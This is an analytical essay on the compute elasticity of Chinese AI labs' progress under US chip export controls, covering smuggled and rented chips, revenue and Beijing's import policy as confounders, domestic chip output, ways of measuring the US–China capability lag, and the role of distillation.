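Other estimates are of similar size, but they provide little independent support. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure to reach its April 2026 estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI took its method of counting sellers from the center. There is also little evidence behind the estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single criminal case.

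Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI found a mismatch in the records for 2024 and 2025 that is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In the largest criminal case on its list, $2.5 billion corresponds to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price per H100-equivalent, the mismatch comes to about 170,000, a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, but the mismatch covers China's trade with only one country.

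Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, while the Institute for Progress puts the share at about a fifth. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI's total leaves out rented chips. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million for those chips lowers the smuggled share to about 23%.

A smuggled chip may also be less useful to a lab than a legal one. Nvidia does not service clusters of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how many smuggled chips work in large clusters.

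### What a partial count does to the elasticity

Suppose that rented and smuggled chips each make up a fifth of China's compute. A count of only legal purchases and domestic production would then cover 60% of the total, so the true amount would be 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, times the count. The gap is larger in ChinaTalk's April breakdown, which lists 460,000 H100-equivalents of legal imports, 904,000 of domestic chips, 452,000 smuggled and 1.03 million rented. On those figures, the count leaves out 52% of the total, and the true amount is about 2.1 times the count.

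An incomplete count makes the shortage look worse than it is, so a given slowdown seems to come from a larger loss of compute. The estimated elasticity is therefore too low. If s is the labs' true compute as a share of what they would have had without the controls, and c is the share that the researcher counts, then

estimated β = true β × ln(s) ÷ ln(c)

The table applies this to labs with a true elasticity of 0.5, when the researcher counts only 60% of their compute.

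| True compute, as a share of what labs would have had | Counted compute | Labs' pace | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | 89% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 30% | 71% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 6% | 32% | 0.41 |

The error is worst when the controls took away little compute. In the first row, the labs lost a fifth of their compute and slowed by 11%. A researcher who thinks they lost more than half will conclude that compute hardly matters. Overlooking stockpiles also lowers the estimate, so a low elasticity from the Chinese record may reflect poor chip counts more than an ability to do without chips.

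Chinese firms that serve users abroad would probably have rented some foreign computing power even without the controls. When a researcher adds the missing chips, that part belongs both in the compute the firms had and in the compute they would have had without the controls. Adding it only to the first makes the loss look too small and the estimated elasticity too high.

A single correction factor would not work for every year. Much of the growth in renting came in 2026, so a factor of 1.67 that fits late 2026 may be too large for 2023. Epoch AI argues that the October 2023 round and the H20 licence requirement also increased the incentive to smuggle. If so, each round removed less compute than its text implies.

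The estimate of American compute also needs a small correction. King attributes about 16 million H100-equivalents to American cloud companies. Chinese firms rent about a million, and subtracting them would lower the American figure by about 6% even if American companies owned them all.

### When labs leak differently

Comparing Chinese labs with one another avoids the problem if every lab's true compute is the same multiple of its counted compute, because the multiple cancels out. But if one lab rents more than another, the result can be wrong in either direction. In the next table, the true elasticity is again 0.5, and the researcher counts 100 units of compute at lab A and 50 at lab B.

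| | A's true compute | B's true compute | A's pace relative to B's | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have 1.67 times their count | 167 | 83 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| Only B rents | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Only A rents | 200 | 50 | 2.00 | 1 |

The researcher sees the same chip counts in all three cases but could conclude either that compute has no effect on progress or that progress is proportional to it.

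Chinese labs do seem to differ in this way. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on overseas data centres. Moonshot is a start-up without a large cloud business, so it may resemble lab B. Alibaba has its own data centres and chip designer, which makes it more like lab A. The direction of the error is therefore unclear.

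Leakage may also be greatest at the labs whose models attract the most attention. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Chinese labs could get those chips only by renting or smuggling them. If the comparison uses these models to represent China, the national average of two-fifths probably understates the share of their compute missing from the count.

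To correct for this, a researcher would need to know how much each lab rents. King is not aware of any cloud provider that shares such figures with the public or the US government. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what percentage of their compute serves Chinese companies, none would say.

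## Money, Beijing's policy and other causes of scarcity

Even an exact count of China's AI chips would not show how much of the shortage came from the US rules. Chinese AI companies earn and invest much less than American ones. Since 2025, Beijing has also rejected chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell. American limits on chipmaking tools and memory have also held down China's own chip production.

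### Confounders and consequences

A confounder is something other than the treatment that affects the outcome over the same period. For example, a weak home market for software could slow Chinese labs whether or not the United States restricted chips. The controls can also slow labs indirectly. A lab that loses chips may have to turn customers away, which leaves it less revenue to spend on research. An estimate of the full effect of the controls should exclude the effect of the weak market but include the effect of the lost customers.

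A single variable, such as revenue, often reflects both the controls and unrelated causes. Suppose the controls slow a Chinese lab by 4 points a year on a capability index, 3 because it runs fewer experiments and 1 because it sells less. Over the same period, weak demand at home reduces its revenue further and slows it by another 2 points. A simple comparison with American labs gives a slowdown of 6 points. Comparing only labs with the same revenue gives 3, because this removes both the 2 points from weak demand and the 1 point that the controls caused through lost sales. To get the correct answer of 4, the researcher needs to know how much the lab would have earned without the controls.

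Adjusting for revenue could also understate how much scarcity harmed DeepSeek. It would mean comparing DeepSeek with an American lab that earns as little, and such a lab probably has a weaker product.

A forecaster who only wants the compute elasticity needs to know how much compute the labs lost, and can worry less about who caused the shortage if nothing else changed along with it. A shortage caused by lack of money doesn't meet that condition, because money also pays for researchers and data. If a lab with a true elasticity of 0.5 loses half its compute, and its smaller budget cuts its progress by a further 10%, it runs at 64% of its normal pace. A researcher who attributes the whole slowdown to compute will calculate an elasticity of 0.65.

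### The gap in revenue and spending

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* lists annual revenue of about $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI, $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, and $1 billion or less for each of Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access and leave out much of their other AI business.

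The spending gap is narrower but still large. The rating agency Moody's forecasts that China's leading technology companies will invest $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65 billion in 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026). It expects the six largest American cloud companies to invest more than $785 billion in 2026 alone. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China's AI buildout is 15% to 20% the size of the American one.

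A spending ratio of five or six to one is close to the compute ratio of six to one that Rhodium forecasts for 2027 if Washington does not tighten enforcement. So money alone could account for most of the compute gap, if Chinese companies would have spent no more without the controls. The elasticity depends heavily on how much compute they would have had without the controls. Suppose the controls have slowed Chinese labs to 80% of the pace they would otherwise have had, and that the labs now have a sixth of American compute. If they would otherwise have matched American compute, they lost 83% of their compute and the elasticity is 0.12. If they could have afforded only a fifth of American compute, they lost 17% and the elasticity is 1.22.

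Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that money had never been the problem for DeepSeek. This is believable, since a rich hedge fund owned it, but it is weak evidence about whether money limited other labs. According to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarises Rhodium's findings, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together raised only about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025.

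The same four companies then raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. Investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI. Yet by that November, engineers at DeepSeek and Moonshot were complaining that a lack of compute had repeatedly slowed their research. If money had been the main limit, the complaints would probably have eased, although new chips take about a year to install, so some of the money may not have added any compute yet.

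American labs were still raising far more. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* compares about $172 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the first quarter of 2026 with $16.2 billion for all Chinese AI start-ups, though the figures come from datasets that use different methods. Large Chinese companies have less room to increase spending than they did a year ago. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 170 billion a year earlier.

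### Did the chip shortage cause the lack of money?

A chip shortage limits how many customers a lab can serve, and therefore its revenue. It also shrinks chip budgets, because companies do not set aside money for chips they cannot buy. The effect on revenue was visible in autumn 2026, when DeepSeek was restricting its chatbot so that it could use more chips for training. DeepSeek devotes over 70% of its compute to training, according to 张, which leaves less for earning money.

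The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 gives a rough size for the second effect. It held up at least $11 billion of orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, about a sixth of what Moody's says leading Chinese technology companies invested in 2025. The companies presumably spent some of that money on other things, such as renting chips abroad, so their total investment fell by less.

Most of the revenue gap also opened after the controls began. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annual revenue of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, a few months after the H800 ban, and $105 billion by August 2026 (Epoch AI, 2026). The gap with the Chinese firms was therefore at most $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, and it is now about $94 billion.

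But timing doesn't establish the cause, because a difference that existed long before can matter more once there is a product to sell. Chinese companies spend only about $50 billion a year on software, less than a tenth of what American companies spend, according to *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*. They can also choose from hundreds of competing models. Prices are low as a result. About 6% of users of MiniMax's consumer apps pay, similar to ChatGPT's 5%, but a subscription to Z.ai's chatbot costs 79 yuan a month (about $12), against $20 for ChatGPT.

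Chinese labs also publish the weights (numerical parameters) of many of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash this way on 26 August 2026. Within 20 days, 26 other companies were offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose between hosts. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic there fell from 88% to 22%, and Z.ai processed 70% fewer tokens even though total use of the model grew. Only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

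Publishing weights may be partly a response to scarcity. Fortune (2026) lists tighter capital, limited compute and a smaller domestic profit pool as separate constraints on Chinese companies, and describes open models as one way they respond. A lab without spare chips gives up less by letting others run its model.

ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* discusses a similar loop, in which low investment and low adoption of AI may cause each other, and calls the two "intermingled". The small software market is the clearest confounder, since it has nothing to do with chips. The turned-away customers and the blocked H20 orders are clearly consequences. Nobody seems to have estimated how the $94 billion divides between them. I suspect the market accounts for more of it, because prices stayed low. Sellers that are short of capacity normally charge more, but Chinese labs' prices remain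 well below American ones despite recent increases.

There is also some evidence of poor allocation. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) described a glut of AI data centres in China, many far from the technology hubs, with chips that did not match what customers needed. The idle centres were of little use to a lab that wanted one large cluster. Local enthusiasm for building probably explains some of this waste and would have existed without the export controls, but builders might have ended up with fewer mismatched chips if they could have bought H100s.

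### Chips that Beijing kept out

Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to get China to resume shipments of critical materials. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. This helps explain why Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China by late August, although Washington had also issued only some of the licences by then. From that summer on, China's own policy caused part of the shortage.

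The same thing happened with the H200 on a larger scale. Washington began reviewing licences case by case in January 2026 and eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing held the chips back. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported in July that officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy some, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they needed and why. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Washington's default was still to refuse licences for chips that Chinese companies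 wanted to run abroad, so the companies had few places to use them.

By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An eight-chip H200 server on the mainland cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times its price a year earlier. Later that month Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China.

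At one H100-equivalent each, the chips in Hong Kong have about three times the processing power of the H20 orders that Washington interrupted in April 2025. They would add 10% to 21% to China's compute, depending on whose total one uses. However, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October would pay for only 120,000 of the reported 600,000 chips, even at $20,000 each. The rest must have been sold earlier or not yet counted as sales, or the two people gave too high a number.

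A researcher who looks only at the American rules would expect Chinese labs to speed up after January 2026. If the licensed H200s would have raised a lab's compute by half, and the elasticity of its pace with respect to compute is 0.5, its pace should rise by 22%. If the chips are in a Hong Kong warehouse instead, the lab's pace does not change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that extra compute has no effect.

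Whether Beijing's policy is a confounder depends on what Beijing would have done without the controls. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, note that the Chinese government identified hardware as a weak point in its 2017 AI plan, so the wish for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. But Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls began, and Beijing had not tried to keep Nvidia's chips out. It seems more likely that Beijing restricted imports because Washington had shown it could cut off the supply. If so, the import restrictions are a consequence of the controls, and a researcher who subtracts their effect will understate what the controls did. This argument is weaker for 2026 than for 2025, since by then Washington had offered a much better chip that Beijing could have accepted.

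For estimating the elasticity, it doesn't matter whether Beijing or Washington keeps a chip out. But Beijing adjusts how many chips it lets in according to the labs' troubles. Analysts in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said it allowed some H200s in to temporarily ease a training bottleneck. If chips arrive when labs are struggling, the data will tend to associate more chips with slower progress. Beijing also wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for serving users, which would protect the labs' published models and leave customers with most of the shortage.

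### Chips made in China

US limits on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory work more slowly than a ban on chip sales, but they reduce the supply of domestic chips that Chinese labs would use instead. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC prints circuits about half as densely as TSMC. Blablová and Rahman also cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

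Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. That is a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, but Huawei's chips are much weaker. Its output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6% at the top of the estimated range. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips, so the national total is somewhat higher.

Memory is the main bottleneck, which shows in how Epoch AI builds up the total:

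| Huawei chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

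The limits on tools and memory are part of the export controls, so they confound estimates of what the ban on chip sales did, but not of what the whole policy did. The bans on chips and tools started within two weeks of each other, so their effects cannot be separated by timing. Huawei was already at a disadvantage because Washington had cut it off from TSMC in 2020. The November 2026 rule makes the effects of individual restrictions harder to separate, because it restricts rented compute and also, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, closes loopholes that let Chinese companies have AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

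State support has the opposite effect. State-backed investors provide 47% of the direct investment in Chinese AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, provide another 14%, according to 凤凰网. The 2017 plan suggests that some of this investment would have happened without the controls. The loss of Nvidia's chips probably increased it, and certainly sent Huawei some customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

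The controls also lead to extra domestic chips, which reduce the harm to Chinese labs. Adjusting for these chips therefore overstates the harm, whereas adjusting for lost revenue understates it. If a lab loses 50 of its 100 units of compute, but the government's response to the controls gives it 15 units of Chinese chips that it would not otherwise have had, then with an elasticity of 0.5 it runs at 81% of its normal pace. A researcher who holds domestic supply fixed will calculate 71%.

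Counting these chips by processing speed also leaves out the work of switching to them. Chinese developers describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, so many labs have kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to serve customers. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, whereas the Wall Street Journal attributed a delay that year to a lack of chips. DeepSeek has since been training its V5 model on Huawei hardware, according to Hindustan Times. If V5 is late, the cause could be too little compute or the months engineers spent rewriting software, and only the effect of too little compute belongs in the compute elasticity.

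## How to measure whether Chinese labs fell behind

The calculations so far treat the pace of Chinese labs as known, but researchers disagree about that too. In April 2026 Stanford University's annual AI Index concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" (reported in Business Today, 2026). The same month CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's newest model and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The two groups measured different things, so both could be right.

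### Counting the gap in months

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. To find the capability lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the top Chinese score and finds how long ago the top American score was last at or below it. It treats scores within one point as equal.

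At the end of 2025, for example, the best Chinese models scored about 145. None had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and came out in April 2025, so the lag was more than eight months. The lag grows daily until a Chinese model passes o3, and then it drops, so a single measurement depends as much on the date as on the labs.

Between 2023 and 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. In the newest estimate, which *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November, Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

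These figures are hard to use in a before-and-after comparison because Epoch AI's data begin in January 2023, three months after the first export controls. The 14-month gap also opened too early for the October 2023 rule to explain it, and more likely reflects how late Chinese labs started on large language models. The lag may have halved after 2024 because the labs were recovering from that late start, so the narrowing doesn't show that the controls helped China.

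Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to the lead to correct for this. A constant error would not affect the trend, but if American labs began holding models back for longer, the measured lag would shrink even if Chinese labs were not catching up.

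The lag is also backward-looking, since it measures how long ago American labs reached the level Chinese labs are at today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes it from the forward-looking lag, the time Chinese labs will need to reach today's American level. If a chip shortage is slowing the Chinese labs, the forward-looking lag is the longer of the two, but nobody can measure it until they reach that level.

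### A small gap in scores, a long gap in time

According to Business Today, the Stanford researchers found that Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7% in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) explains that the comparison uses scores from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

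If the leader's rating was around 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that voters also preferred GPT-5 to the smaller, cheaper GPT-5 mini about 56% of the time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 mini scores 144.2, a level that American labs had passed nearly four months before GPT-5 came out. A small gap in voter preference can therefore correspond to several months of progress.

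The percentage lead means little because Arena ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models.

Tests with a maximum score have a different problem. They saturate when the best models get nearly everything right. Suppose American models score 50, 80, 92 and 97 out of 100 at six-month intervals, and Chinese models follow exactly six months behind. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 12 and then 5, although the lag never changes. Saturation also affected a Bloomberg Businessweek test that asked seven models to build an online coffee shop. Most of them got every function right, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), so the results could be used to compare the models' prices but not their abilities.

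Other measurements from 2026 widen the range of estimates. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison. The state-owned newspaper China Daily gave a lower figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). NDTV reported on a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that covers only cyber tasks and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models, which include nearly all leading Chinese models, with closed ones.

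| Measured by | Period | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Index of many tests | 7 months on average |
| Stanford | March 2026 | Arena votes | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Model performance | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| UK AISI | 2026 | Cyber tasks, open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
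| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Index of many tests, open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Top models' performance | About 3% |
| Epoch AI | November 2026 | Index of many tests | 6 to 7 months |

The percentages fell steeply during 2026, but saturation would produce that pattern even if Chinese labs had gained no ground. Some of the lags in months also fell, which saturation does not explain as easily. But the lag in months can shrink when the leader speeds up, even if the follower does not catch up. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models were nearly nine points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of more than eight months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points in 2026, which it equates to four months. A similar gap in points equaled about half as many months in 2026 because American models were improving faster.

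The estimated gap depends just as much on the choice of test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking. Opus 4.8 was 49 days old, so by that measure Moonshot was at most seven weeks behind. In the British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test on 41 software vulnerabilities, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models achieved it for an average of 20. Chris McGuire, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, interpreted the results as a lag of about six months in cyber capabilities.

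Labs can also tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks this is more likely for models trained on another model's outputs. The government testers use some private tests, which are harder to tune for.

### Training runs, customers and global use

A researcher could compare the largest training runs instead of test scores. Epoch AI estimates that, among 2025 models, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 33. It labels both estimates speculative. By these estimates, Qwen3-Max used less computation than GPT-4 had more than two years earlier. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has grown, but not dramatically.

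The size of a training run is a poor guide to capability. xAI used almost 90 times as much computation for Grok 3 as DeepSeek did for R1, and the two models scored about the same. R1 had the advantage of being a reasoning model, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size. A more basic problem is that training run size helps measure how much compute a lab used, but estimating the compute elasticity also requires a separate measure of progress.

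The number of people a lab can serve may reveal a shortage sooner than its models' scores do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of global compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, and argues that this limits China's reach abroad more than it limits the quality of its best models. Suppose a leading lab has 600 units of compute, a rival has 100, and each uses 60 to train its main model. The two models might score the same, but the leader has 540 units left for experiments and customers, while the rival has 40.

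DeepSeek's outages, Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions and Z.ai's (Zhipu's) cap on sign-ups fit this pattern. But nobody publishes how many customers each lab turned away, so researchers can't compare these shortages with those at American labs. User counts are easier to find: ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. That gap reflects ChatGPT's head start and access to foreign markets as well as chips.

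Global use suggests the opposite. In 2025 CAISI found that use of Chinese models was rising rapidly worldwide, and several of the most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter are Chinese. Epoch AI calls the OpenRouter figures somewhat misleading, because most people who use Anthropic's Claude do so elsewhere. Use also depends heavily on price. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder told Businessweek that he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

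Many customers, including Airbnb and DoorDash, run Chinese models on their own servers, so the Chinese labs need no chips to serve them. If labs publish their weights partly because they are short of compute, scarcity could raise China's share of global use.

### Learning from the comparison group

Interference also affects all of these measures, through knowledge instead of chips. Chinese labs learn from American ones, so their results depend partly on how much compute the American labs have.

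Labs learn much from each other in ordinary ways, as researchers read papers, change jobs and work out how a rival's product must work. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs released their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI also gives an older example, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. American labs also learn from Chinese labs, since they can read what DeepSeek publishes.

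Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, is more direct. Many companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about labs that distil a competitor's model against its terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese labs of this in February 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them.

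In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The White House accused Moonshot of using illicitly obtained data from American labs to train K3. Ahmed reports that Chinese labs reject the claims.

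Anthropic competes with these firms, and outsiders cannot check how it decided which accounts were distilling. A count of messages also does not show how much a model improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the campaigns Anthropic described in February probably had very mixed effects, and notes that most distillation is mundane work such as cleaning up existing data.

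Still, experiments show that distillation can be powerful. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The gains depend on the test and on the size of the model being trained. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, close to R1's 79.8%, while a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI's weak guess is that, across a broad range of tests, distillation lets a lab use several times less compute, but not ten times less.

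### Why followers need less compute

A leading lab spends most of its research compute on finding out what works. A follower knows from the leader's product that a method can work, and often roughly how, so it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, a lab seven months behind needs only about half the compute the leader used. According to ChinaTalk, leading labs also pay a premium for specialised training data and practice environments that often sell for far less a few months later.

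The practice environments matter for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. American firms now use more than half of their compute for this and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Distillation lets a lab that is behind gain some of the resulting skills without doing all of the trial and error itself.

But Chinese labs that follow a leader still have to run many experiments of their own. They also have to train their own models after the leader's comes out, which might take three months, so some lag remains even if they copy perfectly.

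According to ChinaTalk's summary of an Institute for Progress analysis, the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months based on the past relationship between compute and capability. The institute estimates that distillation removes about 6.5 months of that lead, and ChinaTalk thinks all forms of following the leaders together remove slightly more. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Lennart Heim also expects that it would be bigger (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

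These estimates are plausible, but the institute's estimate cannot help researchers infer the compute elasticity from the Chinese record, because it is based on an assumption about how strongly capability depends on compute.

### What a steady lag can hide

If the lag stays at seven months, Chinese labs advance each year by 12 months' worth of American progress. Part of that progress comes from their own research, and the table assumes that the rest comes from copying. It also assumes that Chinese labs have a sixteenth of American compute, whatever the reason for the gap.

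| True elasticity | Months of progress a year from own research | Months a year from copying | Lag now | Lag a year after copying stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 7 months | 9.9 months |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 7 months | 12.1 months |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 7 months | 16 months |

Every row has the same steady lag. In the last row, the shortage has cut the Chinese labs' own research to a quarter of the American pace, but a researcher who subtracts one group's pace from the other's finds no slowdown and estimates an elasticity of zero.

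Copying also weakens the comparison when American labs get more chips, including some that would otherwise have gone to China. The extra chips help American labs move faster, which gives Chinese labs better models to copy. Because Chinese labs (the treated group) receive part of the American gain, the difference between the two groups understates the effect of the extra chips.

The last column of the table suggests a way to tell the rows apart, because American labs are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use software to spot attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If the measures keep working, the lag should widen during 2027, and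 by much more if the elasticity is high.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures, and resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect Claude's coding skills, because a developer who uses it to write software can see each action it takes. Even if distillation stopped completely, Chinese labs could keep reading American research and hiring people who know it, so the lag would widen by less than the table implies. The November 2026 rule also began to restrict rented compute at about the same time, so a wider lag in 2027 could come from the loss of chips or the loss of American models to copy.

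## What Chinese labs would have built without the controls

The effect of the controls is the difference between how capable Chinese labs are and how capable they would be if they had kept buying the best chips. The capability lag instead compares Chinese labs with American ones. Nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done without the controls, so analysts estimate it from indirect evidence, and their estimates differ widely.

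### Three versions of a China without controls

In his DeepSeek paper for CSIS, Gregory Allen called it "entirely possible" that without the controls China would already have been ahead of the United States in AI by early 2025. Before the controls, he wrote, leading Chinese firms were producing more AI patents than their US counterparts, publishing nearly as many highly cited papers and spending nearly as much on data centres. In his later Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he said that without the ban on chip sales China might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips.

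Patents and papers show that China had plenty of capable researchers, but data-centre spending is more relevant because it shows that Chinese companies could pay for hardware before 2022. A million-chip cluster is a much bigger purchase, though. The chips alone would cost $25 billion to $60 billion at the $25,000 to $60,000 per chip that Allen quotes. Moody's put the total investment of China's leading technology companies at about $65 billion in 2025, so the chips would have taken between two-fifths and nine-tenths of that total. The companies would presumably have invested more, however, if they could have bought the chips.

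Allen warns against quick counterfactuals. China came to dominate solar cells and grew strong in electric vehicles without US export controls on either. He doesn't claim that controls would have prevented this, because their effect depends on how complex the technology is, how advanced the targeted country already is, and how well officials design and enforce the rules. The same caution applies to his remarks about patents, papers and spending.

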